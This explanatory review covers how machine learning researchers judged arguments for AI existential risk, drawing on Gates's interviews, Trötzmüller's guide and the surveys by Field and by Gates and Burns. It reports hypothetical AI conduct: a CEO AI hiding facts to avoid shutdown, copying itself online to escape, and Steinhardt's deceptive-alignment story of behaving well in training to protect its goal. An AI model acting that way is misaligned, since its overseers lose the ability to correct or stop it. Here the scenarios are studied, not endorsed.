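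A second AI would not have this disadvantage if it were as capable as the one it was watching. Koçak and colleagues describe a similar proposal by LeCun, in which everyone would have a personal AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them, and the assistant would block the attack like a spam filter. People would still have to align the assistant, so the proposal does not answer the alignment argument, but it could reduce the danger if the two systems don't fail in the same way.

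Some researchers said that people could always stop the machine physically. Gates suggested that it might first copy itself onto the internet. Others proposed not telling the AI that it could be shut down. Gates answered that a system able to operate in the real world would work this out for itself, but admitted that no system in 2022 did anything like this. Gates thought those systems reasoned too poorly and worked in domains that were too simple.

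Duvenaud said that by the time people realize AI is out of control, much of the economy may depend on it, and turning it off would be "so devastating economically" that they won't do it. The AI would not need to outwit anyone for this to happen. Gates had a similar doubt about researchers' claim that society would notice the danger and stop before anyone built AGI, and wondered how good people are at stopping something with so much money and power behind it.

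Oversight is the most direct objection to the instrumental incentives argument. A system with a strong incentive to avoid shutdown may still fail to avoid it if whoever is watching the system is capable enough. Whether they will be depends in practice on the abilities of both the system and its overseers, and in early 2022 neither Gates nor the researchers had the systems needed to settle the question.

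### Doubts about AGI and worries about misuse

Researchers who said AGI would never come most often said they couldn't see it happening based on current progress. Some thought human biology or creativity was special, or that a machine would need a body. Others thought people would first have to understand the brain completely. Gates often replied that evolution had produced human intelligence and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution.

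The neuroscientist thought current methods were very unlikely to be enough. They told Gates that AI was improving exponentially, but that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". In other words, growth that will later level off looks at first like growth that will continue.

Another interviewee doubted that GPT-3 was coherent enough to pursue a goal. The interviewee said it seemed to have many personalities because it had learned from so many people's writing, and asked how far this would "interfere with its ability to create and execute plans". Gates suggested training a model on one person's writing instead, if there were enough data. The interviewee was not persuaded and answered that this would take an enormous amount of text.

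These doubts affect how urgent the problem is, but they don't count against either argument, because both arguments concern what highly capable systems would do if they existed. Gates sympathized with people who wanted to wait, saying that nobody in the 1950s could have made much progress on alignment without knowing about deep learning. Seven of the 97 interviewees said they would need to know what type of AGI people were building before they could work on making it safe. If AGI were 300 years away, waiting would be sensible. But this objection has weakened more than the others, because it relied on a forecast based on the systems of early 2022, and AI has since advanced much faster than many of these researchers expected.

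Seventeen interviewees said misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment. Gates's script had no question comparing the two, so this count includes only people who brought it up, and others may have agreed. Eleven said AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks, such as nuclear war.

Both are claims about priorities. Someone can accept every step of the alignment argument and still think a dictator with an obedient AI is the more likely disaster. Solving alignment would not help much with that, because a perfectly aligned system would do what the dictator wanted.

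Duvenaud worried about both dangers and asked why people in AI safety did not talk more about "runaway governments or social movements". Duvenaud thought that AI would make it easier for a regime to control its people, and that a permanent dystopia like North Korea was possible even without AI. At the end of the call, Gates, the interviewer, conceded being less worried about current institutions, "though maybe I should be more".

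### Where people misunderstood

Some researchers rejected the instrumental incentives argument because, they said, AI won't become conscious. But the argument doesn't require consciousness. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can predict that it will win no games while it is off, and it can do that without any experience of wanting to live. Gates tried to steer people away from the subject of consciousness for this reason. The neuroscientist did not make the related mistake of thinking that the argument assumes a built-in survival drive, perhaps because Gates had just explained that nobody had given the CEO AI one.

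Researchers often brought up *Terminator*, mostly to complain about the public. Gates recalled them saying that "this is not a Terminator situation". Ten interviewees have an answer on record about public perceptions of AI, and the analysts gave all ten the same tag, for the view that the public needs more education or has an inaccurate or fearful picture of AI. This shows that researchers were tired of the film's image of AI, but not that they mistook Gates's argument for it.

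The term "AI safety" caused more confusion. Although 76% of the interviewees had heard of it, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The neuroscientist, who knew only the first term, connected it with AI ethics and took it to mean methods for making sure a system does what it is supposed to do. This definition is reasonable but broad enough to cover both a self-driving car and a superhuman CEO. Duvenaud told Gates that people were deliberately mixing up the field with projects like "making a robot nanny that won't hurt your kid". The confusion affected a few answers to Gates's question about career plans. It probably affected the verdicts less, because Gates explained both arguments in full before asking the neuroscientist about either term.

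Misunderstandings are harder to notice when the person agrees. The neuroscientist gave two reasons for accepting the alignment argument. The first was that designers have to state the objective clearly, however well the system optimizes it, which is close to what Gates meant. The second, which they discussed for longer, was that a society or a company would never agree on an objective. That is a political problem that would remain even if engineers could make an AI do exactly what any one person wanted.

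Gates then separated the two problems, saying that "even with one person, you still might have trouble". The neuroscientist agreed and talked about how little anyone understands these systems, which is relevant to Gates's version. But a researcher who had stopped at the political point could have received a "valid" tag for agreeing with a different claim. In the seminar, a listener rejected the same argument because humans would have to align their own values first, so the same thought about human disagreement can lead people to either accept or reject the argument.

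Still, people who argue about existential risk often contradict each other and don't just talk past each other. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about it from podcasts, and judged that no one person could hold both in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% for conclusions about AI and jobs. But podcast guests have usually thought about the subject before, and most of Gates's interviewees had not.

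### One conversation from start to finish

When asked at the start of the interview what worried them most about AI, the neuroscientist named government surveillance and military targeting, both forms of misuse. They expected AI to matter less in 50 years than many people assume, and did not think it would change "whether people are kind or cruel to one another". They thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to cause society to collapse.

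The neuroscientist thought AGI was at least 50 years away and would not be more precise when Gates suggested a hundred years or a thousand. Gates asked whether larger versions of current systems might be enough. The neuroscientist replied that every small advance takes a great deal of work, and that progress could hit a limit at any of the many remaining steps. When Gates cited the successes of DeepMind and OpenAI, the neuroscientist called those results extremely impressive, but also said they did not want to do this type of work, "which is maybe biasing my response".

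Twenty minutes in, the interviewee sounded likely to reject the case for existential risk, but when Gates presented the alignment argument, they agreed with it completely. They could do so without giving up their doubts about AGI, because Gates had asked them to imagine that it already existed.

The discussion of the shutdown story went less smoothly. After objecting to profit as a goal, the neuroscientist turned to adversarial examples. If a tiny change to a picture can make a network give a completely different answer, they reasoned, a much larger system could go wrong in vastly more ways. This is a good argument for expecting accidents, but the CEO AI in Gates's story leaves facts out of the memo because the plan works, not because of a malfunction.

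Gates later said that the adversarial examples were "a little bit different than the argument made here". Gates then restated the argument and added that some people see an existential risk in it. The neuroscientist replied that the examples were only meant to show how easily and often things already go wrong, and said it would be "much, much, much worse" with a general system that interacts with people over a long time.

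The interviewee accepted that the danger could be severe, but never said whether a system would have a reason to avoid being shut down, even after hearing the argument twice. Gates did not ask again. Of the usual objections to the shutdown argument, the interviewee raised only the one about the system's objective, and soon moved on from it.

The interviewee told Gates "you don't have to convince me too much" about existential risk, but did not think their own field was contributing to the problem. Gates agreed that it probably wasn't. At the end of the call, Gates asked whether they had changed their mind about anything. They said they hadn't, particularly, and that they didn't expect interviews to have that effect. They still thought that AI was hard to control and could do great harm, but that the most dangerous kind was a long way off.

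In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates warned young effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, against treating researchers as a crowd that is easy to influence. Established researchers have a more developed picture of the world, and a new idea has to fit into it. Gates compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, independently of how good the arguments are. Gates also reported learning "a lot about gaps in my models" from the interviews.

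### The interactive walkthrough

*AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023) is an online guide to the objections, meant to recreate the experience of being interviewed. Lukas Trötzmüller wrote it with help from Gates and took most of the objections and replies from Gates's interviews. He also drew on his own interviews with 22 effective altruists, chosen because they doubted either the case for existential risk or the importance of working on it.

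The guide has chapters on when generally capable AI might arrive, alignment, instrumental incentives, the ways AI could be dangerous, and safety work. A chapter opens with an argument, and the reader marks whether they agree. Readers who disagree choose from a list of objections, and each objection leads to a short article with possible counterarguments. They then mark whether the counterarguments seem plausible and return to the start of the chapter. The chapter on how AI could be dangerous has no counterarguments. At the end, readers can compare their answers with those of the average visitor.

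The guide is better than an interview in one respect, because everyone reads the same explanation and the same reply. It also records whether a reply seemed plausible to someone who had just raised the objection. But visitors choose to take part, and Trötzmüller released the guide first to effective altruists and people working on alignment, so the average visitor may be very different from the average machine learning researcher.

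A fixed list of objections is also a poor substitute for follow-up questions. The neuroscientist's answer about adversarial examples was neither a clear agreement nor one of the standard objections, and a person had to notice that it was about something else. Trötzmüller and Gates saw this limitation. Trötzmüller thought parts of the reasoning could be more solid, and both worried that a long text arguing against readers who disagreed might only make them more resistant.

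## Reactions to written presentations of the risk

Two small studies measured how machine learning researchers respond to written arguments like those in Trötzmüller's guide. In 2022 Gates and Burns asked conference authors to rate eight introductions to AI safety. Severin Field later had AI experts read one of four texts, chosen at random, and recorded their beliefs before and after. In both studies researchers preferred some texts to others, but there is no good evidence that any text changed their minds.

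### The pilot study

Gates and Burns called their study a pilot, and about 28 authors took part. Gates explained in the comments on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* that the same people rated everything in a fixed order, and that the times set aside for the material add up to three and a half hours. Participants could watch the talks or read transcripts, and they could see who had produced each piece. They rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it, all on seven-point scales.

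The participants' overall favourite was *More Is Different for AI* (2022), a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who runs a machine learning group at Berkeley. They read the introduction and the first three posts. Gates's June seminar talk, which made the case for existential risk and described the interviews, came second. The next three were an essay by Sam Bowman of New York University urging NLP researchers to engage with AI safety, *Frequent arguments about alignment* by John Schulman of OpenAI, and Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the 2014 reply to Lanier. Schulman's piece is a dialogue between a "Skeptic" and an "Advocate", mostly based on conversations with machine learning colleagues who don't specialize in safety.

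The three least popular items were Paul Christiano's 2019 talk on current alignment research, Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, and Joe Carlsmith's 2021 talk *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. Gates and Burns thought all three were great and knew that effective altruists liked them.

The table shows where each text came on each question. A range means that Gates and Burns treated several texts as tied.

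| Text by | Liking | Agreement | How informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
| Cotra | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Steinhardt's posts and Gates's talk, the two most liked, had similar average scores for liking of 5.7 and 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One commenter calculated that if researchers in general liked the two equally, a gap at least this large would still appear about 29% of the time. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people, but the gap is weak evidence that researchers prefer Steinhardt's posts. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are larger and less likely to be due to chance.

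### What the readers complained about

In their written answers, participants repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fears. They wanted writers to be "realistic" and not "speculative", and they asked for empirical evidence.

Some of these complaints are about presentation. A writer can make an argument less frightening, or find a better-known person to sign it, without changing its premises. But better writing could not have satisfied the request for evidence in 2022, when Gates admitted that no existing system tried to copy itself to avoid being shut down. A reader who wanted to see this happen before believing in it was objecting to the argument itself.

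Steinhardt's series was partly about this disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes Steinhardt's distinction between an "Engineering approach" and a "Philosophy approach" to AI safety. Engineers look at existing or past machine learning systems, such as the one whose boat circled for points in CoastRunners, for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. Philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. One such thought experiment is the CEO AI that leaves facts out of a memo to avoid being shut down.

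Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side but came to think that machine learning researchers underrate the philosophical approach. Larger systems have repeatedly shown abilities that smaller ones lacked, so experience with current systems may be a poor guide to the next ones. *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, the third post in the series, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built from layers of uranium. A pile of 56 layers would do nothing, but an uncontrolled pile of 57 would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Someone who had only seen piles of up to 56 layers would have plenty of empirical evidence that piles were safe.

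Fermi knew where the threshold was because he understood the physics and measured the pile as it grew. Steinhardt thought AI researchers had neither the theory nor the measurements, and recommended combining thought experiments with well-chosen experiments on real systems.

The order of the readings may partly explain the complaint about philosophy. Participants read Steinhardt's series just before Carlsmith's talk and Cotra's essay. They had therefore just learned a name for the style of argument those two use, and had read that people with an engineering outlook tend to find it confused and ungrounded. Some participants may have objected to that style anyway, but in other words. Gates and Burns could have tested this by giving half the group the texts in a different order.

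### Why readers preferred some texts

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred material aimed at a machine learning audience, which tended to come from machine learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. The ranking doesn't show that technical framing persuades, because the texts differed in many ways at once. There were also only eight texts, a small sample for drawing conclusions about kinds of text, even if the 28 readers' preferences were typical.

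The authors' standing in the field is one possible explanation. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell were established AI researchers. Cotra and Carlsmith worked at a philanthropic foundation, and Carlsmith is a philosopher. A reader may find a bold claim interesting from a respected colleague but speculative from a stranger. But Gates, whose doctorate was in neuroscience, came second, and Christiano, who had done machine learning research at OpenAI, came sixth. So standing can't be the whole explanation, though it might be much of it.

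The items' popularity did not closely follow their length. Participants watched or read 37 minutes of Carlsmith's talk, the least popular item, and 48 minutes of Gates's, which was more popular. Schulman's dialogue took about 15 minutes and ranked fourth.

Readers may also have preferred the texts that claimed the least. A commenter on the pilot noted that the two most direct pieces about existential risk were probably Cotra's and Carlsmith's, which did badly, and that some of the popular ones were less insistent about it. Researchers can agree with Steinhardt's main claim, that AI systems will change in kind as they grow, without thinking about extinction.

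The third post in Steinhardt's series, however, presents a thought experiment about "deceptive alignment". Designers train a system by scoring its actions and adjusting it whenever it scores badly. Suppose the system has come to want something else and cares about the long run. By its own standards, it gets one point for each round in which it does what it wants. Training lasts 100 rounds, and use afterwards lasts 10,000. If the system does what it wants from the start, the adjustments might change its goal after five rounds, so it gets five points. If it behaves perfectly throughout training, the adjustments leave its goal alone, and it gets 10,000 points afterwards. A system that intends to behave badly later therefore does better by behaving well in training.

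This is a version of the instrumental incentives argument, with the system protecting its goal instead of its off switch. It is about as philosophical as the texts that readers disliked, but Steinhardt treats it differently. Steinhardt recalls first finding the story "pretty crazy and implausible", then gives several reasons to doubt it, including that "complex stories are almost always wrong" and that nobody has explained why training would produce a system that maximizes a reward of its own. Steinhardt still does not find these doubts reassuring, and ends with research that a reader could start on, such as inspecting a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

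Participants rated the series as a whole, so we don't know what they thought of this post. But their favourite text included a story about a scheming AI, so it's unlikely that researchers dislike thought experiments in general. They may mind them less when the writer shares their doubts and suggests something they can do.

Gates's talk is the best counterexample to the idea that researchers like whatever claims least. Nearly half of the part they watched argued for existential risk, and it still came second. But the rest was about what other AI researchers think, which people in the field naturally find interesting. Researchers also liked the talk more and found it more informative than the pieces by Bowman, Schulman and Russell, but did not agree with it more.

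Christiano's talk also didn't fit the pattern. It was an overview of research directions rather than a plea to worry about extinction, and Christiano knew the field well, but it ranked only sixth. Neither a technical subject nor a modest claim seems to have been enough for a higher ranking.

Another reader of the pilot objected to its underlying assumption that the arguments are right and only need better framing. The participants were experts, and a low score for Carlsmith may mean they thought the argument was weak. Gates replied that the interviews had looked at researchers' reasons, and that researchers and effective altruists may have different goals. But the objection still applies to the ratings, because a seven-point scale doesn't show whether participants disliked the argument or its presentation.

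No participant in the pilot reported their level of concern both before and after reading. The closest measure is the question on agreement, but readers can agree with a text because they already believed what it says. One person pointed out to Gates that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. The results are therefore more useful for judging what researchers will be willing to read than what will convince them. Gates and Burns mostly used them to judge what researchers would read, and recommended more short technical introductions, more published papers, and lists of problems that researchers could start working on immediately.

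### A randomized reading

Field's experiment came closer to measuring persuasion. It was part of a survey of 111 people, mostly academics, with at least some graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each person then read one of four randomly assigned texts, which took less than five minutes, and rated the statements again.

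One reading was an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the same essay that Gates and Burns used. The second came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned of dangerous technologies, mainly other than AI. The third was a vivid scenario of the near future from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The last was a news article from *WIRED* magazine about a way to block malicious uses of AI. It did not mention AGI or existential risk, and Field used it as a baseline.

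People who had read Russell's essay gave the most favourable answers when asked whether the arguments and evidence in their reading were "plausible and convincing". In the pilot, the same essay had come only fifth of eight. The two results are compatible, because the essay was compared with different texts and Field asked a different question. But they show that readers can learn little about a text from its ranking alone.

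After the readings, people were slightly less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more inclined to say that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field concluded that the data were too weak to show that the readings had any effect. The four groups also responded similarly, even though they read very different texts.

Random assignment is a real improvement on the pilot, since it makes it unlikely that the people who read Russell were simply more sympathetic to begin with. The groups were tiny, however. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest difference between two groups of n people that a study can reliably detect is roughly

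2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

With n = 22, this comes to about 0.84 standard deviations. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the average answers of two texts' readers would have had to differ by a full point, the distance from "neutral" to "agree", to be detected. Very few five-minute readings on any subject change experts' views that much.

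Field also had everyone's earlier answers, so one can compare how much people changed instead of where they ended up. If the correlation between the first and second answers were 0.8, the smallest detectable difference between two texts would fall to about 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.6 points, which is still a large effect for such a short text.

The experiment was better at detecting a change in the whole group. With 87 people and the same correlation, an average shift of about a quarter of a point would probably have been statistically significant. So the results suggest that brief passages like these don't change experts' views much on average, but they provide almost no evidence about whether Russell is more persuasive than Aschenbrenner.

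Field took the small shifts as support for the idea that experts hold "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews" and may be defensive about them. That could be true, but reading one excerpt for five minutes is a weak test of how fixed someone's opinions are. About half of those who answered Gates's follow-up email said their interview had a lasting effect, though the direction is unknown.

Two features of the design could have hidden a difference between the texts. The baseline article was about stopping malicious use of AI, and reading about misuse may itself make people more worried about catastrophe. Also, 24 of the 111 people left before the last part of the survey. If those who hated Aschenbrenner's scenario were more likely to leave, the remaining responses would make it look more persuasive than it was.

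Even a much larger version of the experiment would not have shown why people found Russell more convincing. He is a famous AI researcher who co-wrote a standard textbook, and his excerpt set out the alignment argument more directly than the other readings did. Randomly assigning people to readings doesn't separate the effect of his reputation from the effect of the argument.

Field also asked what people found most implausible or problematic about their reading, and published a few of the replies. One person wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Two others criticized extrapolating trends into the future, evidently with Aschenbrenner in mind. One said that if Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued forever, transistors would become smaller than the shortest length that physics allows.

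These complaints resemble the ones in the pilot, but they concern a forecast of when very capable AI will arrive. Someone can reject that forecast and still accept both the alignment argument and the instrumental incentives argument, as the neuroscientist in Gates's interview came close to doing. Aschenbrenner did offer data, including graphs of growing computing power, and some readers still found the case speculative. Numbers and technical detail are evidently not enough for readers who don't accept the step from the data to the conclusion.

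### One advocate's conversations

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2022) also supports the advice to begin with technical problems. Hobbhahn had discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students, while he was a student in Tübingen, Germany. This count includes short chats and conversations at poster sessions as well as long discussions.

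In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn reports that most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but strongly disliked alarmism. When he gave existential risk as the reason to care, they were less likely to take him seriously. He thought this was understandable, because he is sceptical himself when people say that nuclear power plants or fertilizer will end civilization and he can't see how. People were more interested when he opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of interpreting or controlling a neural network. He says it usually worked to ask them to consider how good GPT-3 was, how good a similar system might be in ten years, and what could go wrong if nobody understood it.

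A commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's poster already mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans. Hobbhahn answered that many of the conversations did get to existential risk, but only after half an hour on other things, and that his wording mattered. Saying there are plausible arguments that AI could cause extinction, but that experts are very uncertain, seemed clearly more persuasive to him than "We're all gonna die". His advice is about when to raise existential risk and how to word it. Neither Field nor Gates and Burns tested whether the same claim is better received at the end of a text than at the beginning.

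Hobbhahn found that a detailed account of how deep learning could go wrong, like those by Cotra and the researcher Richard Ngo, "usually worked well". This seems to contradict the pilot, in which readers ranked Cotra's essay second from last. The most likely reason for the difference is that Hobbhahn explained the argument in person. He could leave out what didn't interest the listener, answer objections as they came up, and connect the argument to the listener's own research. If so, readers in the pilot objected more to Cotra's essay than to its argument. Possibly, too, polite listeners hid their doubts from Hobbhahn.

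Hobbhahn noticed that doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even ones that had not been peer reviewed. The eight items in the pilot were all talks, blog posts or essays, so even the favourites may have been at a disadvantage with this audience.

People who agreed that AI safety was a very big problem seldom changed what they worked on, and many preferred to describe their existing research in a way that sounded more like safety. They knew that they had to publish to stay in academia and that alignment was a risky subject for a career. Gates found a similar gap between agreeing about the problem and being willing to work on it. This gap limits what any framing can achieve, since better wording doesn't make a career change less risky.

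All this is the experience of one person, Hobbhahn, who was judging his own advocacy. He kept no systematic record of which opening he had used with whom. He found the conversations much easier than three years earlier, but by then he was more senior and more practised, and AI had improved. Any of these changes could also explain why his later, more technical approach seemed to work better than his early attempts to convince people. When someone asked which senior academics had been receptive, he replied that his sample was too small for general conclusions.

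The dislike of alarm may also be particular to academics. Hobbhahn said in a later comment that he had since been talking more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and had found them much more receptive. He thought the idea of building something smarter than us that we can't control was "quite intuitively scary", and this seemed to help in those conversations.

### Whether any framing backfired

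People sometimes say that a frightening or philosophical presentation "backfires", which strictly means that it leaves people less concerned about the risk than they would have been without it. This is different from disliking it, since a researcher can find Carlsmith's talk tedious and overdramatic and still come away slightly more worried, or enjoy Steinhardt's posts and come away reassured. Showing that a text backfired requires measuring readers' concern and comparing it with that of people who didn't read the text.

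The pilot had neither, so its low scores for Cotra and Carlsmith are evidence only of dislike. The academics Hobbhahn spoke to took him less seriously when he began with existential risk, but he didn't measure their beliefs about AI before or after. They may have thought less of him without changing their minds about the risk. Even so, it would be harder to explain the arguments to people who had stopped listening.

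Of the three studies, only Field's could have detected a backfire, and it found a small overall shift toward more concern. This counts against the idea that reading about AI risk generally makes experts less worried, though a particular text could still have backfired. On the same assumption about how stable people's answers are, groups of 22 were probably too small to detect a text that lowered concern by a third of a point compared with another.

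Nobody has shown that any of these presentations backfired, but the research is too limited to rule it out. A proper test would vary only the opening or the author's name, and ask readers about their concern before and after reading. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a more realistic effect for a short text, it would need about 390 readers for each version, or about 160 if their answers were as stable as assumed here.

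## Subfield, familiarity and prior belief

In Gates's interviews, 58% of NLP researchers and 57% of computer vision researchers never called the alignment argument valid, compared with 30% in reinforcement learning and 18% in safety-related areas. Most of these groups are too small to support strong conclusions. Field, who later surveyed 111 experts, suggested that sceptics are often unfamiliar with AI safety research. Scepticism and unfamiliarity are weakly correlated in that survey, and it is hard to tell which causes which.

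### Subfields in the interviews

Gates's team sorted the interviewees into subfields both by how they described their work at the start of the call and by the interests on their websites and Google Scholar pages. The team trusted the second method more, and most of the table relies on it. "Rejected" means that someone never called the argument valid, so a few of these people may only have been unsure.

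| Subfield | People | Rejected alignment | Rejected alignment, sorted by own description | Rejected instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| NLP | 11 | 58% | 57% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 62% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 9 | 50% | 43% | 44% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 42% | 48% | 42% |
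| Optimization | 13 | 38% | – | 46% |
| Robotics | 8 | 38% | 20% | 50% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 55% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 31% | 42% |
| Safety-related | 17 | 18% | 17% | 29% |
| Inference | 9 | 12% | – | 22% |

The head counts are for the instrumental incentives argument. In some subfields one or two more people judged the alignment argument, and the 58% for NLP is probably seven people out of 12. With only 12 people, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the true figure for NLP researchers could easily be anywhere from 30%, the same as the figure for reinforcement learning, to 86%.

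The percentage of researchers who rejected the alignment argument varied across the 12 subfields slightly more than expected by chance. The standard deviation was about 16 points, compared with about 14 for groups of these sizes if every subfield had the same rejection rate of 42%. The groups also overlap, because the team could put one person in several subfields. The table has 171 subfield assignments for about 90 people.

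The results also depend on how interviewees are sorted into subfields. When the team used people's own descriptions of their work, deep learning was the third most sceptical of 12 groups, with 55% rejecting the alignment argument. When the team sorted the same answers using people's websites, deep learning was ninth, with 35% rejecting the argument. Only about ten people had described their work as deep learning, whereas 26 listed it as an interest.

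The result for researchers in safety-related areas is among the firmer ones, since both methods give nearly the same figure and their difference from other researchers is unlikely to be pure chance. But the group combines people working on interpretability, privacy, security and fairness with the few who already worked on alignment, who were judging the premise of their own research.

Both methods also give the same result for reinforcement learning. Researchers in that field regularly see systems exploit a badly chosen reward, as the boat in CoastRunners did, so the alignment argument may have matched their experience. They were no more receptive than average to the argument about instrumental incentives, which 42% of them rejected, compared with 40% of everyone who answered. That fits the explanation, because in 2022 they had not seen a system try to avoid being shut down, but with only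 20 people it remains a guess.

*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* lists inference and reinforcement learning as subfields that Gates hoped to approach more often, and computer vision and optimization as less promising. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to email next, but the table doesn't show that vision researchers in general reject the alignment argument.

### Expecting AGI and having heard of alignment

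People who said AGI would happen were more likely to accept each argument, with correlations of 0.28 for alignment (92 people) and 0.27 for instrumental incentives (89 people). Most people who accepted an argument also expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected the arguments. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes expecting AGI as "approximately a prerequisite" for concern.

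This is a little odd, because Gates asked everyone to assume that AGI existed before judging the arguments. Some people may not have taken the assumption seriously, or may have reasoned that a machine nobody will ever build can't be dangerous. Some interviewees may also have agreed with most of what Gates put to them, which would produce the same correlations even if the beliefs were unconnected.

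Researchers' AGI timelines were a poor predictor of whether they accepted the alignment argument. Those who expected AGI within 50 years and those who said more than 200 years both accepted it more often than those who said 50 to 200 years. This pattern is hard to explain except by chance.

People who had already heard of AI alignment were only somewhat more likely to accept the alignment argument. Of the 55 people who accepted it, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Calculated from the totals, roughly 64% of those who had heard of AI alignment accepted the argument, compared with 53% of those who hadn't. With groups of about 40 and 57 people, this 11-point gap could easily be due to chance. However, the gap is in the same direction for the instrumental incentives argument, and *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* calls the overall link weak but fairly robust.

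The interviewees who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, but seniority does not seem to explain this. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which re-examined the 2022 ESPAI answers, reports that people with five years of experience or less saw greater risk than those with more. The two findings are compatible if the people with a high h-index in Gates's young sample were mostly productive researchers early in their careers. But together they don't support the claim that the most accomplished people in the field are the most concerned.

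Gates also noticed a weak tendency for researchers with a higher h-index to expect AGI sooner. In the much larger 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that respondents' citation counts had no significant effect on when they expected machines to outperform people at every task.

### Nine statements from the interviews

In a survey published in 2025, Field tried to find out which beliefs lie behind disagreement about the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimated a response rate of 10%. Most had published at NeurIPS, but the list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that does better scientific, technical and mathematical research than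 the best human scientists.

Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, then reworded the top nine as statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages below use answers given before the reading experiment.

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
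|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
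| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from seven people. The industry averages are consistent with 14 people. If one safety researcher changed an answer from "disagree" to "agree", that group's average would shift by almost 0.3 points.

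None of the nine statements expresses the alignment argument. Respondents rated statements about whether AIs will have goals and whether anyone can switch them off, but not about whether AIs will fail to pursue what their designers intended. The objection that developers will solve alignment in the normal course of their work is also missing. The survey is therefore much more informative about views on instrumental incentives than about views on alignment.

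Even the statement about self-preservation differs slightly from the instrumental incentives argument. In its full wording, the drives "spontaneously emerge", which sounds like an instinct appearing without a cause. The argument involves no such instinct, so someone could accept the argument and still disagree with the statement.

Seventy-seven percent of respondents say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% say such risks are overstated. Because the two figures add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a researcher may think that the public debate exaggerates a danger and that the people building the technology should still worry about it. "Should be concerned" is also easy to agree with, because it doesn't commit anyone to a probability or a change in their own work.

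By the same calculation, at least 19% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too far away to worry about. Those people were presumably thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI. One respondent, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another named slow harm to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. The 77% therefore includes people who worry mainly about misuse or social damage, so quoting it alone overstates support for the two arguments.

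The sceptics were not generally hostile to safety research. The industry group was the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, yet it disagreed slightly more than the safety researchers did with the claim that safety work wastes time. The two groups had just 14 and seven people, so that difference means little, but only 17% of the whole sample agreed with the claim.

### Tools and agents

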